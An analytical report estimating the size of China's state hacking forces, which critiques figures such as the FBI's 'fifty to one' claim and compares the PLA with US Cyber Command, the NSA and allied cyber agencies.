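# Estimating the size and resources of China's state hacking forces

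## Who hacks for the Chinese state, and whom an estimate can count

China's state hacking forces are the people and organisations that break into foreign computer networks for the Chinese government, and those who supply them with software flaws, tools and recruits. They include a civilian intelligence service, the national police, an arm of the military and many private companies. Beijing does not publish how many people do this work, so the available figures come from officials of other governments, security firms, and researchers who read Chinese job advertisements and tenders. The best known is an FBI claim that Chinese hackers outnumber the bureau's own cyber staff by at least fifty to one. The meaning of such a figure depends on which organisations and jobs it covers, which the people who quote it seldom specify.

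### The organisations

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, conducts most of the country's cyberespionage abroad, according to *China's Cyber Capabilities* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. Chen's *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2022) describes how the ministry's provincial departments run operations against foreign agencies, companies and dissidents. The ministry's 13th Bureau supports them. It presents itself publicly as a software-testing centre, and its offshoots employ tool developers and penetration testers, who probe systems for weaknesses. An estimate that counted only the Beijing headquarters would miss much of the force.

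The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police, has extensive domestic duties. Its provincial network detachments look for intrusions into Chinese systems, investigate internet crime and take down content that the Communist Party considers harmful. Counting all of its network police as state hackers would therefore include many people who work as censors or detectives. The ministry also buys hacking services from private firms, including i-Soon, whose internal files leaked in 2024.

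The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has had a Cyberspace Force since 19 April 2024, when it broke up the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare. Earlier texts refer to much the same people as the Strategic Support Force or its Network Systems Department. Costello (2025), in *The Cyberspace Force*, pieced together the new structure from thousands of recruitment notices, procurement documents, research papers and news items. Five regional Technical Reconnaissance Bases, headquartered in Nanjing, Guangzhou, Chengdu, Shenyang and Beijing, collect and analyse technical intelligence for the military theatres. A sixth body of equal rank, the Cyberspace Operations Base, oversees offensive hacking. Costello counted the bases' offices, from about seven under the eastern base to at least ten under the southern and northern ones, but gave no staff total and wrote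 that specific numbers are hard to come by.

Contractors are private companies that state bodies pay for intrusions, tools, stolen data or support. Kozy (2022), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, traced the MSS's use of outsiders to the early 2000s, when the ministry probably had little hacking skill and China had many patriotic hacking groups. Contractors now take on very large jobs. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) attributes Salt Typhoon, a campaign inside several American telecommunications companies, to a Chinese cybersecurity firm. Kozy adds that the MSS tolerates crimes its contract hackers commit for their own profit, so even a complete staff list of such a company would overstate the hours its staff work for the state.

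Universities supply research and, above all, recruits. The PLA trains network-warfare personnel at its own Information Engineering University and also seeks out students at leading civilian universities, partly through security competitions. Kozy describes a candidate whom PLA recruiters had approached but who chose the MSS because it offered better pay, an easier application and no military dormitory. DeSombre (2022) told the same commission that both China and the United States are short of cyber personnel, but that contractors and academic institutions would let China's capabilities grow despite the shortage.

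The last group is the cyber militias, units of civilian volunteers led jointly by local governments and the PLA. Their members keep ordinary jobs at state-owned companies, universities and security firms. They mainly help to defend networks, though some also train for attack. Green (2025), in *Mobilizing Cyber Power*, examined 136 of these units but did not attempt a full order of battle, because local offices create and disband them at short notice and their members change. Chen thought in 2022 that the militias lacked talent and struggled in larger exercises. Three years later, Green found them more professional and judged that select units could move quickly to front-line work. However, Green's two case studies are of units at Qihoo 360 and Antiy, both leading security companies, so they are a weak basis for judging a provincial telecoms unit.

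### The PLA's three kinds of force

Chinese military theorists have their own way of dividing all this up. About once every fifteen years the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences issues *The Science of Military Strategy*, a consensus text by dozens of senior authors. In the 2013 edition they acknowledged for the first time that China had network attack forces. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare*, an article from 2015, sets out the three types they named:

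- Specialised military network warfare forces: operational military units that carry out network attack and defence.
- PLA-authorised forces: teams of specialists in civilian organisations, including the MSS and the MPS, that have the military's authorisation to carry out network warfare.
- Non-governmental forces: outside groups that attack and defend networks of their own accord, and that the state can organise and mobilise.

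The scheme has serious gaps as a basis for counting. The word "authorised" reflects the military's view of who is in charge, and the 2015 article raises the possibility that the PLA was asserting its authority in a contest with the civilian ministries. A company paid by the MSS has no obvious place in the list, since it neither acts on its own initiative nor belongs to a ministry. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Latest Indication of the PLA's Network Warfare Strategy* points out that all three types may serve defence as well as offence, so their combined total would not be the number of attackers.

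### The jobs behind one intrusion

An intrusion takes several trades. The operator, meaning the person who actually carries it out, practises only one of them.

A hacking operation starts with finding a way in. Researchers search widely used software for flaws, and the most valuable are zero-days, which attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of them. Chinese rules require companies and researchers to report the flaws they discover to the government before they tell the makers, so people who have never hacked anybody add to the state's stock. Kozy describes a group working for the MSS in Hainan that used one flaw a month before the public learned that researchers at Qihoo 360 had discovered it. Estimates can reasonably differ on whether to count those researchers as state hackers.

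Developers then turn the flaw into a working exploit and write the software that maintains access afterwards. According to Costello, research units under the Cyberspace Operations Base do much of this work in the Cyberspace Force, and they also look for flaws and break encryption. MSS operators buy some of their tools on criminal marketplaces. Other staff run the rented servers and hijacked devices that hide where an attack comes from. The US Department of Defense describes one such network from 2024, with 200,000 infected devices around the world, including home-office routers.

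The operator breaks in only after that, then moves from machine to machine and copies data out. Two groups can share even this step. Kozy describes an intrusion into a European target in which MSS officers paid contractors to enter the victim's systems and spread through them. The contractors then passed their access to the officers.

Hacking operations also need people to process the stolen data. Translators put foreign documents into Chinese, analysts pick out what matters, and managers decide what to go after next. The amount of data can be enormous. Nikita Shah writes in *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, that the Salt Typhoon intruders sifted masses of telecommunications data finely enough to identify specific people, including Donald Trump and JD Vance.

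The proportions between these jobs vary. Before the military reforms that began in 2016, the PLA's departments, services and regions each kept their own people to find software flaws, build tools and buy infrastructure. Costello argues that the Cyberspace Operations Base now lets them share this support, which lowers the cost of each operation. Some sharing may also occur between institutions. In early 2021, several groups, some with suspected ties to the MSS and others to the PLA, had the same exploit for Microsoft's Exchange email servers, and Kozy thinks some of them probably had it before Microsoft released its fix. So even an analyst who knew the number of operators could not multiply it by a standard ratio to get the number of people supporting them.

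### The perimeter

The perimeter of an estimate is the rule for which people it counts. A hypothetical unit of 1,000 people might have 100 operators and 300 people who find software flaws, build tools and run infrastructure. The other 600 would translate, analyse, manage and do support work.

| Rule | Who counts | "Hackers" |
|---|---|---|
| Operators only | The people who carry out intrusions | 100 |
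| Technical staff | Operators, flaw-finders, toolmakers and infrastructure staff | 400 |
| Whole unit | Everyone, including translators, analysts and managers | 1,000 |

Each count is correct under its own rule, but the three also change differently over time. If the unit hires 200 more translators, the count grows by a fifth under the widest rule and stays the same under the other two.

Real organisations widen the range further because they don't employ only hackers. The Department of Defense lists the Cyberspace Force's duties as cyberspace warfare, electronic warfare, technical reconnaissance, psychological operations and influence operations. Unit 32090, one of the units Costello traced, does electronic warfare from sites with 30-metre dish antennas for tracking and jamming satellites. A count of everyone in the Cyberspace Force therefore includes antenna crews and propagandists as well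 as hackers. A single text can also mix broad and narrow groups. Shah writes of a talent pipeline into the MSS and the PLA that reaches "into the hundreds of thousands", and elsewhere of "thousands of actors" who use covert methods against foreign networks. The commentary defines neither group. The larger figure covers competitions, universities and militias, so a reader who repeated it as the number of Chinese hackers might overstate that number by a factor of a hundred.

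Another error is counting people more than once because they belong to more than one organisation. According to Chen, militia and reserve units typically draw members from the MPS and the MSS, as well as from research institutes and telecommunications companies. An engineer at a security firm could be listed as a contractor's employee, a militia member and a source of reported flaws, and an analyst who added up the three lists would count the engineer three times. A plain headcount also gives a volunteer who trains occasionally the same weight as a full-time operator. Some estimates would do better to count full-time equivalents, but that requires knowing how people spend their time, which is harder to find out than where they work.

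### Four things that "size" can mean

Besides the number of people, size can mean money, activity (how many intrusions the forces carry out), or results (how many victims they reach and what they take). Each of these measures is a poor proxy for the others.

The state can add hacking capacity by spending on contractors, zero-days and servers without adding anyone to its payroll, and activity can rise without new staff. The security firm CrowdStrike reported 150 percent more China-linked intrusions in 2024 than in 2023, a figure the Department of Defense repeats, but this does not show that the workforce grew by the same proportion. The same operators may have worked faster with shared tools. CrowdStrike also counts only the intrusions it detects, so better detection would raise the figure too.

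The number of victims is an even weaker guide to the size of a hacking force. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recounts that after the Exchange intrusions of 2021, experts estimated at least 30,000 victims in the United States and up to 250,000 worldwide within days. The campaign began with one group, which Microsoft named HAFNIUM, but unrelated hackers could then exploit the same flaw. A small team with a useful flaw can compromise tens of thousands of victims, while a large team may spend a year breaking into a single well-defended network, which may be a more important target.

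### What China publishes

China publishes none of these four quantities for its hacking forces. For a long time it denied having any. In 2013, for example, a military magazine stated that "the Chinese military has never supported any hacker attack or hacking activities". The National Cyberspace Security Strategy of 2016 called for cyber forces "commensurate with our country's international standing" but gave no number. The government announced the Cyberspace Force in 2024, saying its purpose was to defend the country's networks, and the force appeared in a Beijing parade in September 2025.

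China keeps its hacking forces' staff numbers, budgets and missions secret, and partly conceals their names. PLA units go by five-digit cover numbers, such as Unit 32046 for the eastern reconnaissance base. Costello found three other titles for the Cyberspace Operations Base, including "Information Technology Force" and "Cybersecurity Base", and could not tell why it had them. But secret organisations still have to hire graduates, put up buildings and buy equipment, and their researchers file patents and publish papers. Costello used these traces to give street addresses for all six bases.

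Foreign governments also have classified sources, but they may know less than the confident figures they publish suggest. Ferren, Segal and Doshi write in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report, that neither Washington nor the companies it works with can see clearly how far Chinese hacking extends or how it is done. They still judge that China's cyber apparatus rivals the American one in scale.

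## Officials' headcount claims, from the 2000s to the FBI's fifty to one

Beijing publishes no staff totals, so the available figures come from American officials, anonymous sources and journalists. Those from 2008 to 2022 range from 10,000 to more than 400,000. They are of little use for measuring growth, because the highest dates from 2011 and the latest is less than a sixth of it. The figures differ mostly because sources count different groups of people.

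| Published | Total | People it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 10,000 or more | China's "cyber force" |
| January 2010 | 180,000 | 30,000 military "cyberspies" and 150,000 private-sector experts |
| March 2010 | 50,000 to 100,000 | Civilian members of one hacker coalition |
| 2011 | Over 400,000 | Patriotic internet users who hack with state encouragement |
| 2016 | Up to 100,000 | Hackers and signals intelligence troops in one PLA department |
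| 2022 | Up to 60,000 | PLA cyber personnel |

### Totals from 2008 to 2011

The lowest figure, "10,000 +", comes from *China's Cyber Forces* (2008), a profile on the website Military.com. The profile also credits China with an advanced botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and electromagnetic pulse weapons. It lists patriotic hacker groups such as the Honker Union separately, so the 10,000 presumably covers people in state service. They could all be operators, or they could include everyone who works on electronic warfare.

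The figure of 180,000 Chinese "cyberspies" comes from Gerald Posner's article *China's Secret Cyberterrorism*, which The Daily Beast published on 13 January 2010, the day after Google disclosed an attack on its systems from China. A senior FBI analyst described a classified FBI report to Posner on condition of anonymity. According to the analyst, the Chinese army had since 2003 built a network of over 30,000 military cyberspies and more than 150,000 private-sector computer experts to steal American military and technological secrets. Posner does not explain how the FBI arrived at either number, and readers could not check the report because it was classified.

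Five-sixths of that total are civilians, so it depends mainly on how the FBI decided which civilians to include. It might cover both full-time contract hackers and an engineer who once sold the army a software flaw. The report's other numbers don't help much. It counted 90,000 attacks from China on US Defense Department computers in 2009, up from 44,000 in 2007. If 180,000 people were working to steal American secrets, that is one attack a year for every two of them, though they would have had other targets too. Posner also describes a Chinese program that scanned American networks for weaknesses thousands of times a minute, so the number of attacks is a poor guide to the number of people.

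Two months later the magazine Foreign Policy published the article behind another much-quoted range, 50,000 to 100,000. The range refers to the civilian members of a single coalition, whose leader, a hacker known as SharpWinner, took part in a Chinese-American "hacker war" in 2001 and disappeared from public view in 2007. Later writers have wrongly presented the range as the magazine's estimate of the personnel in China's "hacker army", and some have misdated it to 2017. China Digital Times' *China's Hacker Army* (2010), posted that March, quotes the article at length, and the quoted passages describe the Google break-in as current news.

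The Foreign Policy article criticised Western accounts that imagined a central cyber bureau with an army of professionals, though people later used the article to support that idea. It said these accounts overlooked freelancers. The security firm Damballa had just concluded that the Google attack looked like the work of amateurs. Membership of a volunteer coalition is also a loose category, since someone who defaced a website in 2001 and never hacked again could still have been on the rolls.

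StrategyPage (2011), a military news site, gave the largest total, over 400,000. That total covers patriotic internet users whom the government encourages or organises to hack, many of whom the site calls "rank amateurs" who can handle only simple tasks. The site also counts over 100,000 such people in Saudi Arabia and over 40,000 in Iraq. Totals this large are plausible only if the criteria for inclusion were very loose.

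### The PLA's 100,000 and 60,000

Estimates of the military alone cover fewer people, but they still do not all count the same ones. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Military Revamps Cyber Warfare, Intelligence Forces*, written soon after the PLA announced its reorganisation at the end of 2015, discusses the Third Department of the old General Staff, or 3PLA. This department handled signals intelligence, the interception of foreign communications. The article states that it "is believed to have" as many as 100,000 people, but does not attribute the estimate to anyone.

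The 100,000 figure is a poor estimate of the number of military hackers. It counts the Third Department's signals intelligence troops, including codebreakers and linguists, along with its network attackers, and it leaves out the Fourth Department. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the Fourth Department had the mission of attacking networks, while the Third defended them and collected intelligence.

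The commission's 2022 report is the best-known source for a total of 60,000. It puts the PLA's "cyber personnel" at "as many as 60,000", a number it describes only as reported, and says they could take part in cyberwarfare. The commission heard this number at a February 2022 hearing from Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution. *U.S. Military Strategy and Domestic Policy Coordination* (Schneider 2022) put estimates of the PLA's cyber workforce at up to "50,000-60,000". Its only reference for the range is an article about an incident in Mumbai, published on 3 March 2021 in the trade magazine National Defense. The commission's figure is therefore at least two steps removed from any original count.

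Schneider gave a range and described headcounts as one of several proxies that offer only "a crude way to estimate capabilities". The commission used only the top of that range and compared it with the roughly 6,000 people in the US Cyber Mission Force, the teams that carry out US Cyber Command's operations. It called the Americans "operators" and the Chinese "personnel". The two counts cover different groups of people, and the commission's ratio of ten to one depends on that difference.

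The same page of the commission's report cites a database in which the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, classed 18.2 percent of the units in the Strategic Support Force's cyber arm as offensive. If all 60,000 people served in that arm and its units were of equal size, about 10,900 would belong to offensive units. Neither assumption is safe, and some of those 10,900 would be managers or toolmakers. Still, the calculation shows that the number of operators could be far below the published total.

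The military figures of 30,000 for 2010, 100,000 for 2016 and 60,000 for 2022 come from sources that counted different groups, so they don't show how the PLA's hacking force changed over time. There is no sign that the force tripled and then shrank by two-fifths.

### Fifty to one

The claim people now quote most often came from Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, at a House Appropriations subcommittee hearing on 27 April 2023. Joe Warminsky's news article *China's hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff 'at least 50 to 1'* quotes the prepared remarks. Wray said that even if all the bureau's "cyber agents and intel analysts" worked only on the threat from China, there would still be at least fifty "Chinese hackers" for each member of the "FBI Cyber personnel".

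Wray was there to request funding for the FBI, which wanted another $63.4 million for cyber work in fiscal 2024, including 192 new positions, and $27.2 million to protect its own networks. The day before, the House had narrowly passed a 22 percent cut to the bureau's funding, The Washington Times (2023) reported. About two weeks later, Wray presented the same budget request to the Senate in *Federal Bureau of Investigation Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2024*.

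The request would hardly have changed the ratio. The FBI's own summary lists 192 positions, of which 31 were for special agents, 8 for intelligence analysts and 153 for professional staff, the bureau's term for employees who are neither. Semafor, however, reported that the money would help the FBI employ 200 more cyber agents. If the bureau had 1,000 cyber agents and analysts, which is roughly what the next calculation suggests, adding 39 would have reduced the ratio from fifty to one to about forty-eight to one.

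### The total behind the ratio

Wray did not say how many hackers China has, so readers have to estimate the number from the size of the FBI's cyber staff. The best public figure covers only agents. The Cipher Brief (2023) quotes Bryan Vorndran, then the head of the FBI's cyber division, who told Congress in 2022 that the bureau had "more than 800 cyber-trained agents" in its field offices. Fifty hackers for each of 800 agents would be 40,000 hackers.

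But Vorndran's figure leaves out analysts, whom Wray's comparison included. The FBI's overall staffing allows a rough correction. Its budget request for fiscal 2025 listed 13,623 special agents and 3,337 intelligence analysts, or about one analyst for every four agents (FBI, 2024). The previous year's new cyber positions had nearly the same ratio, with 8 analysts to 31 agents. If existing cyber staff also have this ratio, 800 agents would work with about 200 analysts, and the implied number of Chinese hackers would rise to 50,000.

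Wray's wording complicates this, because his sentence begins with "agents and intel analysts" but ends with "FBI Cyber personnel", which could include professional staff. Professional staff, many of whom do technical work, made up four-fifths of the requested positions. At the bureau's usual mix of staff, 800 agents would correspond to almost 2,200 employees in total.

| FBI staff on one side of the ratio | Number | Chinese hackers at 50 to 1 |
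|---|---|---|
| Cyber-trained agents | 800 | 40,000 |
| Agents and analysts (estimate) | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Agents, analysts and professional staff (estimate) | 2,180 | 109,000 |

Every hundred people added to the American count add 5,000 to the Chinese total. The result could also be lower than the table suggests, because "cyber-trained" describes a qualification, and some of the 800 may have been working on other cases. If only 600 worked full time on cyber cases, the agents-only total would be 30,000. The second row is the most natural reading of Wray's words, so 50,000 is a reasonable estimate of the number his claim implies, though that number could be much higher or lower.

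Even then it is a minimum, because Wray said "at least", so the claim is compatible with almost any of the larger totals. The PLA's supposed 60,000 would give exactly fifty to one if the FBI had 1,200 cyber agents and analysts. For the 180,000 in the classified report of 2010 to give the same ratio, the FBI would need 3,600, more than all the intelligence analysts in the bureau. With 1,000 staff, the ratio would be 180 to one, and "at least 50" would still be true. The ratio therefore cannot show which total is right, or whether the FBI had abandoned its earlier one.

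### Which hackers, and who counted them

"Hackers" is even less clear than "FBI Cyber personnel". In April 2023 Wray spoke of "Chinese hackers", which could include criminals with no ties to the state. He told the same hearing that it was getting harder to distinguish the nation-state threat from the cybercriminal one. A year later he referred to "the PRC's hackers" (PRC stands for People's Republic of China), which sounds more like people who work for the government. Wray did not define either phrase, so it is unclear whether they cover contractors, militia members, researchers and toolmakers.

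A total of 50,000 would be unremarkable if it covered everyone in the Chinese system. If the PLA alone has tens of thousands of cyber personnel, the MSS, its contractors and the companies that hack for the police could easily bring the total past 50,000. But 50,000 operators would be a very large number, several times the 10,900 people that the IISS percentage suggests for the PLA's offensive units. The broader reading is safer because Wray's wording doesn't limit the claim to operators.

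The FBI does not appear to have published a method for either side of the ratio. It may well have a classified estimate with definitions and a range of uncertainty, but the public has only a round number preceded by "at least". Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the bureau counted people in identified units, extrapolated from the groups it was investigating, or used another agency's estimate. Each method would produce different errors; extrapolating from investigations, for example, would miss teams the FBI had never detected.

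The ratio is also a poor measure of the balance between the two countries, because it compares hackers with investigators. The FBI is one of several American agencies that deal with Chinese hacking, and its cyber agents also handle ransomware gangs and hackers from Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ratio may fairly describe the bureau's workload, but it does not mean that China has fifty hackers for every American one.

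### Repetitions since 2023

Wray presented *Federal Bureau of Investigation Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2025* to the House subcommittee on 11 April 2024 and repeated that China's hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least fifty to one. The bureau requested $7 million for additional cyber investigative capabilities, down from $63.4 million a year earlier. It also requested $85.4 million to restore national security and law enforcement personnel to their 2023 level.

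The ratio had not changed in a year. A measured ratio would normally change a little as the FBI hired and lost staff and as its estimate of the Chinese side improved. Perhaps "at least 50" was loose enough to remain true, or perhaps nobody had redone the calculation. Either way, the 2024 statement repeats the first claim and adds no independent evidence for it.

The FBI does not appear to have published a revised ratio in 2025 or 2026. In September 2026 Brett Leatherman, the new head of its cyber division, announced a cyber strategy and described hackers working on Beijing's behalf as a "significant risk" (Combs 2026, *FBI announces cyber strategy as Treasury 'cracks down' on China-linked criminals*).

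Meanwhile, the American side of the ratio may have changed. Lucas (2026), in *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, reported that the bureau had sharply reduced its counterintelligence squads because President Trump and FBI Director Kash Patel were concentrating on violent crime and immigration. Those squads are separate from the cyber division, so the old figure of 800 agents may still be about right. But if it fell to 600 while China kept 40,000 hackers, the ratio would rise from fifty to one to about sixty-seven to one. People who quote the 2023 ratio as current are assuming that neither side has changed since.

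### "Every other major nation combined"

Wray also said in the 2024 testimony that "the PRC has a bigger hacking program than every other major nation combined", as quoted in NTD's *Wray* (2024). People sometimes confuse this with his remark at the April 2023 hearing that China had stolen more American personal and corporate data than all other nations combined. A few very large thefts could make the earlier remark true however many hackers China employed. The 2024 claim is about the programme itself, though "bigger" could refer to staff, money or the number of operations.

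Taken literally, "every other major nation" includes the United States, so the claim would have to hold against the American military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors, plus Russia, Britain, Israel and the rest. The commission's ten-to-one comparison cannot establish this, because the Cyber Mission Force is only part of the American total. Schneider wrote that the Defense Department's entire cybersecurity workforce is difficult to estimate.

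Other evidence supports a weaker claim. The commission cites security firms' findings that China exploited more zero-days between 2012 and 2021 than any other nation. That puts China ahead of each rival individually, but doesn't show that it exceeds them combined. If China's cyber apparatus is roughly equal in scale to the American one, as Ferren, Segal and Doshi's judgement suggests, it cannot be larger than the American one and all the others combined. The commission also cites national rankings by Harvard's Belfer Center and the IISS that placed the United States first and China second, but these measured capability rather than size, so they don't refute Wray.

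The claim is easier to believe if Wray meant only foreign adversaries. In 2023 he had named Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China, which has several times the population of those three countries combined. StrategyPage's 2011 figures also fit this reading, with over 400,000 patriotic hackers in China and about 285,000 in Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Iraq combined, but these are the same loose counts of amateurs as before, and the United States is not on the list. Wray was probably right about the number of people if he meant only adversaries. No published count supports the literal claim, which includes the United States, and it conflicts with the most recent outside judgement of scale.

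## Comparison with American and allied cyber forces

The FBI investigates intrusions, so its closest Chinese counterpart is the network police of the MPS rather than the hackers in Wray's comparison. The main American organisations that break into foreign networks are Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. General Paul Nakasone, who then headed both, described the FBI to Congress as a partner that acts under its own legal authority (*Posture statement of Gen. Paul M. Nakasone*, 2022).

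The choice of American organization can change which side appears larger. Wray's claim implied roughly 50,000 Chinese hackers against about 1,000 FBI agents and analysts, a ratio of fifty to one. The US Defense Department had 60,763 people in its cyber units at the end of 2024, so using that figure instead gives a ratio of less than one to one. That ratio is also misleading, because at least a third of the department's cyber personnel run communications networks and do not conduct attacks.

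### The Cyber Mission Force

People comparing the two militaries usually use the Cyber Mission Force for the American side. The Defense Department began building it in 2012, and by 2018 it had 133 teams and around 6,200 people, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In April 2022 Nakasone said it had 133 teams and about 6,000 service members, including National Guard and Reserve personnel on active duty. He expected it to add 14 teams over the next five years, which would mean about 630 more people at the 2022 average of 45 per team.

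*DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, gives a more recent and lower count. At the end of 2024 the teams had 5,113 people (1,601 from the Navy, 1,555 from the Army, 1,453 from the Air Force and 504 from the Marine Corps), plus 87 contractors. This is about 900 fewer than Nakasone's figure from less than three years earlier, but the force may not have shrunk that much. He gave a round number, which may have reflected planned strength, whereas GAO counted only filled posts.

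Many of these people defend networks. Cyber protection teams guard military systems, other teams counter foreign hackers who threaten the country, and others carry out operations for regional commanders. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites media reports that slightly more than half of the original 133 teams defend the department's networks. If all the teams are about the same size, that leaves some 2,500 people for everything else. Not all of them are operators, because the national and combat mission teams have separate support teams.

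### The rest of the defence workforce

The Cyber Mission Force is a small part of the American total. Cyber Command and the units aligned with it, including the Cyber Mission Force, had 14,542 staff and 6,285 contractors at the end of 2024. Across the Defense Department, including Cyber Command, GAO counted 434 organisations that conduct cyberspace operations, with 60,763 staff and 9,501 contractors.

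For the largest total, GAO counted everyone assigned to a cyber unit, whatever their job, and "cyberspace operations" includes setting up, securing and maintaining the military's own networks. The Air Force's communications squadrons alone account for 20,046 people. The contractors also differ greatly from the Chinese companies that carry out intrusions for the MSS. More than 2,500 of the contractors work for cybersecurity service providers, which protect the networks of other parts of the department.

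In other respects the count is too low. It leaves out 3,038 Navy posts for running networks aboard ships, because those posts belong to the ship's crew rather than to a cyber unit. It also omits special operations personnel, whose numbers are classified. Another 3,390 people who handle budgets, staffing, policy and training for the cyber units appear in a separate total. GAO did not count personnel who provide intelligence support.

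The Defense Department had no list of its cyber organisations or staff when GAO began its audit. GAO first identified 134 organisations with officials' help, then found another 360 by reading documents, searching the internet and asking more questions. The work took almost two years, with the department's cooperation. GAO also found large gaps between authorised and actual staffing. One organisation had 113 authorised posts but only 46 people, while another had 144 people for 86 posts. Analysts who estimate a PLA unit's size from its place in the hierarchy can easily be wrong by as much.

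Budgets are even harder to compare. The U.S. Defense Department requested $14.5 billion for cyberspace activities in fiscal 2025, but that includes cybersecurity and research as well as operations. Cyber Command's commander controls much less, nearly $4 billion, according to *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (Rudd, 2026). China publishes no equivalent of either figure.

### The NSA and the allies

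The US government keeps the NSA's size secret. Outside estimates usually range from 30,000 to 40,000 people, but they are old and rough. GAO's count of 60,763 people would include almost none of them, since the groups it lists account for all but eight of that total and the NSA is not among them. Still, adding the NSA to Cyber Command could count some people twice, because the two share a commander and work closely together. The Congressional Research Service notes that the NSA also lent staff and equipment to the command in its early years.

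Like the PLA's old Third Department, the NSA employs many people who are not hackers, so its total staff can be compared only with the total for Chinese signals intelligence.

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had about 7,000 staff in the early 2020s, according to official figures. The National Cyber Force, which GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence run together, carries out Britain's offensive operations. Press reports at its launch in 2020 gave a target of about 3,000 people by 2030. The two figures can't safely be added, because the second is a target and many of the 3,000 may come from GCHQ. The Australian Signals Directorate combines signals intelligence, cyber defence and offensive operations in one agency. In 2022 the Australian government announced A$9.9 billion over ten years to expand it, with 1,900 new posts.

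Counting these allies makes the most difference when the comparison is narrow. All of GCHQ would add only about a tenth to the US defence total. But if Britain's National Cyber Force reaches 3,000 people, it will be larger than the US mission teams that do not defend military networks, which have about 2,500. The British figure may include more support staff, however.

### Sixty thousand against six thousand

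The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's ten-to-one ratio compares 60,000 PLA personnel who "could support cyberwarfare missions" with 6,000 Americans in designated teams. Most of the 60,763 people in GAO's count could also support cyber missions in some way, but the commission counted only those in the mission teams.

Later in the same chapter, the commission writes that "PLA cyber operators" outnumber those of the Cyber Mission Force by nearly ten to one. It had earlier described these PLA personnel as people who could support operations, not as operators.

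A better comparison depends on who the 60,000 are, which no published source explains. In 2022 the Strategic Support Force's cyber arm carried out reconnaissance and attack for the PLA, while the Joint Staff Department oversaw the defence of Chinese networks. If the 60,000 all belonged to the Strategic Support Force's cyber arm, the closest American match would exclude communications squadrons and consist of Cyber Command, its aligned units and the part of the NSA that does similar reconnaissance. If they also include people who maintain and defend the PLA's networks, the whole American total is the right counterpart.

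### Shares of units and shares of people

The commission also claims that China "devotes a greater proportion of its cyber personnel to offensive operations". Its evidence is the IISS database, in which 18.2 percent of the units in the Strategic Support Force's cyber arm focus on offence, compared with 2.8 percent of the units under US Cyber Command. These are percentages of units, so they support a claim about personnel only if offensive and defensive units are about the same size.

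The offensive share of a force's units can differ widely from the offensive share of its people. Suppose a force has two offensive units of 200 people each and nine defensive units of 1,000 each. The offensive units are 18.2 percent of the units but contain only 400 of the 9,400 people, or about 4 percent. If the offensive units were the large ones, their share of people would be far higher than 18.2 percent.

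Real units do vary this much in size. In GAO's data, the Army organisations aligned with Cyber Command average 253 people and the Air Force ones 83. The percentages may also be based on very few units, since 2.8 percent is one unit in thirty-six and 18.2 percent is two in eleven. The IISS may have counted more units in the same proportions, but if it counted only eleven Chinese units, reclassifying one would move the Chinese share by nine percentage points.

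The American share looks very different when measured in people. The 2,500 or so members of mission teams that do not defend military networks make up about 17 percent of the 14,542 staff in Cyber Command and its aligned units, or 12 percent with contractors included. These figures overstate offence, since some of those teams gather intelligence or give support. Even so, they suggest that the sixfold gap between the two countries could come largely from how the IISS sorted and counted units.

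The IISS comparison includes the Coast Guard's cyber command and National Guard cyber units on the American side, but only a single department on the Chinese side, leaving out the militias. If the National Guard units are mainly defensive, including them lowers the American percentage without changing the number of attackers.

Definitions of "offensive" also differ. The IISS uses the word for operations that deny, degrade, disrupt or destroy an opponent's networks or data. A unit that breaks into a company to steal designs would not count, though most people would call its members hackers. The estimate of 10,900 people in the PLA's offensive units therefore probably misses many of its spies. American military doctrine is broader, and GAO lists exploitation, which can include gaining unauthorised access to an adversary's network, as part of offensive operations.

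### Ratios under matched perimeters

The table below compares the two militaries under three perimeters. The numbers in brackets include American contractors.

| Perimeter | PLA | United States | Chinese personnel per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: people in offensive units or teams (estimates) | 10,900 | 2,500 | 4.4 |
| Middle: the main cyber force | 60,000 | 14,542 (20,827) | 4.1 (2.9) |
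| Wide: everyone in military cyber units | 60,000 | 60,763 (70,264) | 1.0 (0.9) |

The narrow ratio, 4.4 to one, is the least certain because the Chinese and American figures are both estimates and are based on different definitions of offence. Counting the PLA's spies would raise it. Applying the IISS's 2.8 percent to Cyber Command's 14,542 staff would also raise it, to 27 to one, because that gives only 407 Americans. But 407 is hard to reconcile with the dozens of teams that have tasks other than defending military networks, so 4.4 to one is more plausible.

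The PLA total is 60,000 in both the middle and wide rows because there is no separate estimate for each perimeter, so at most one of the two ratios can be right. The middle ratio applies if the 60,000 are the staff of the Strategic Support Force's cyber arm, but that arm also handled electronic and psychological warfare, so China's advantage in hackers would be smaller than the ratio. The wide ratio applies if the 60,000 include the people who run the PLA's networks. If those people aren't included, China's total under the wide perimeter would be higher, perhaps much higher.

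Counting signals intelligence staff on both sides could also close the gap. If the 60,000 include people who intercept and translate foreign communications, as the older estimate of 100,000 for the Third Department did, the American total should include the NSA. Adding the NSA's estimated 30,000 to 40,000 people to Cyber Command's 20,827 staff and contractors gives roughly 51,000 to 61,000, about the same as the Chinese total.

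The ratio between the two militaries therefore most likely lies between rough parity and a Chinese advantage of about four to one. The commission's tenfold ratio falls outside this range because it uses a broad definition of China's cyber forces and a narrow definition of America's.

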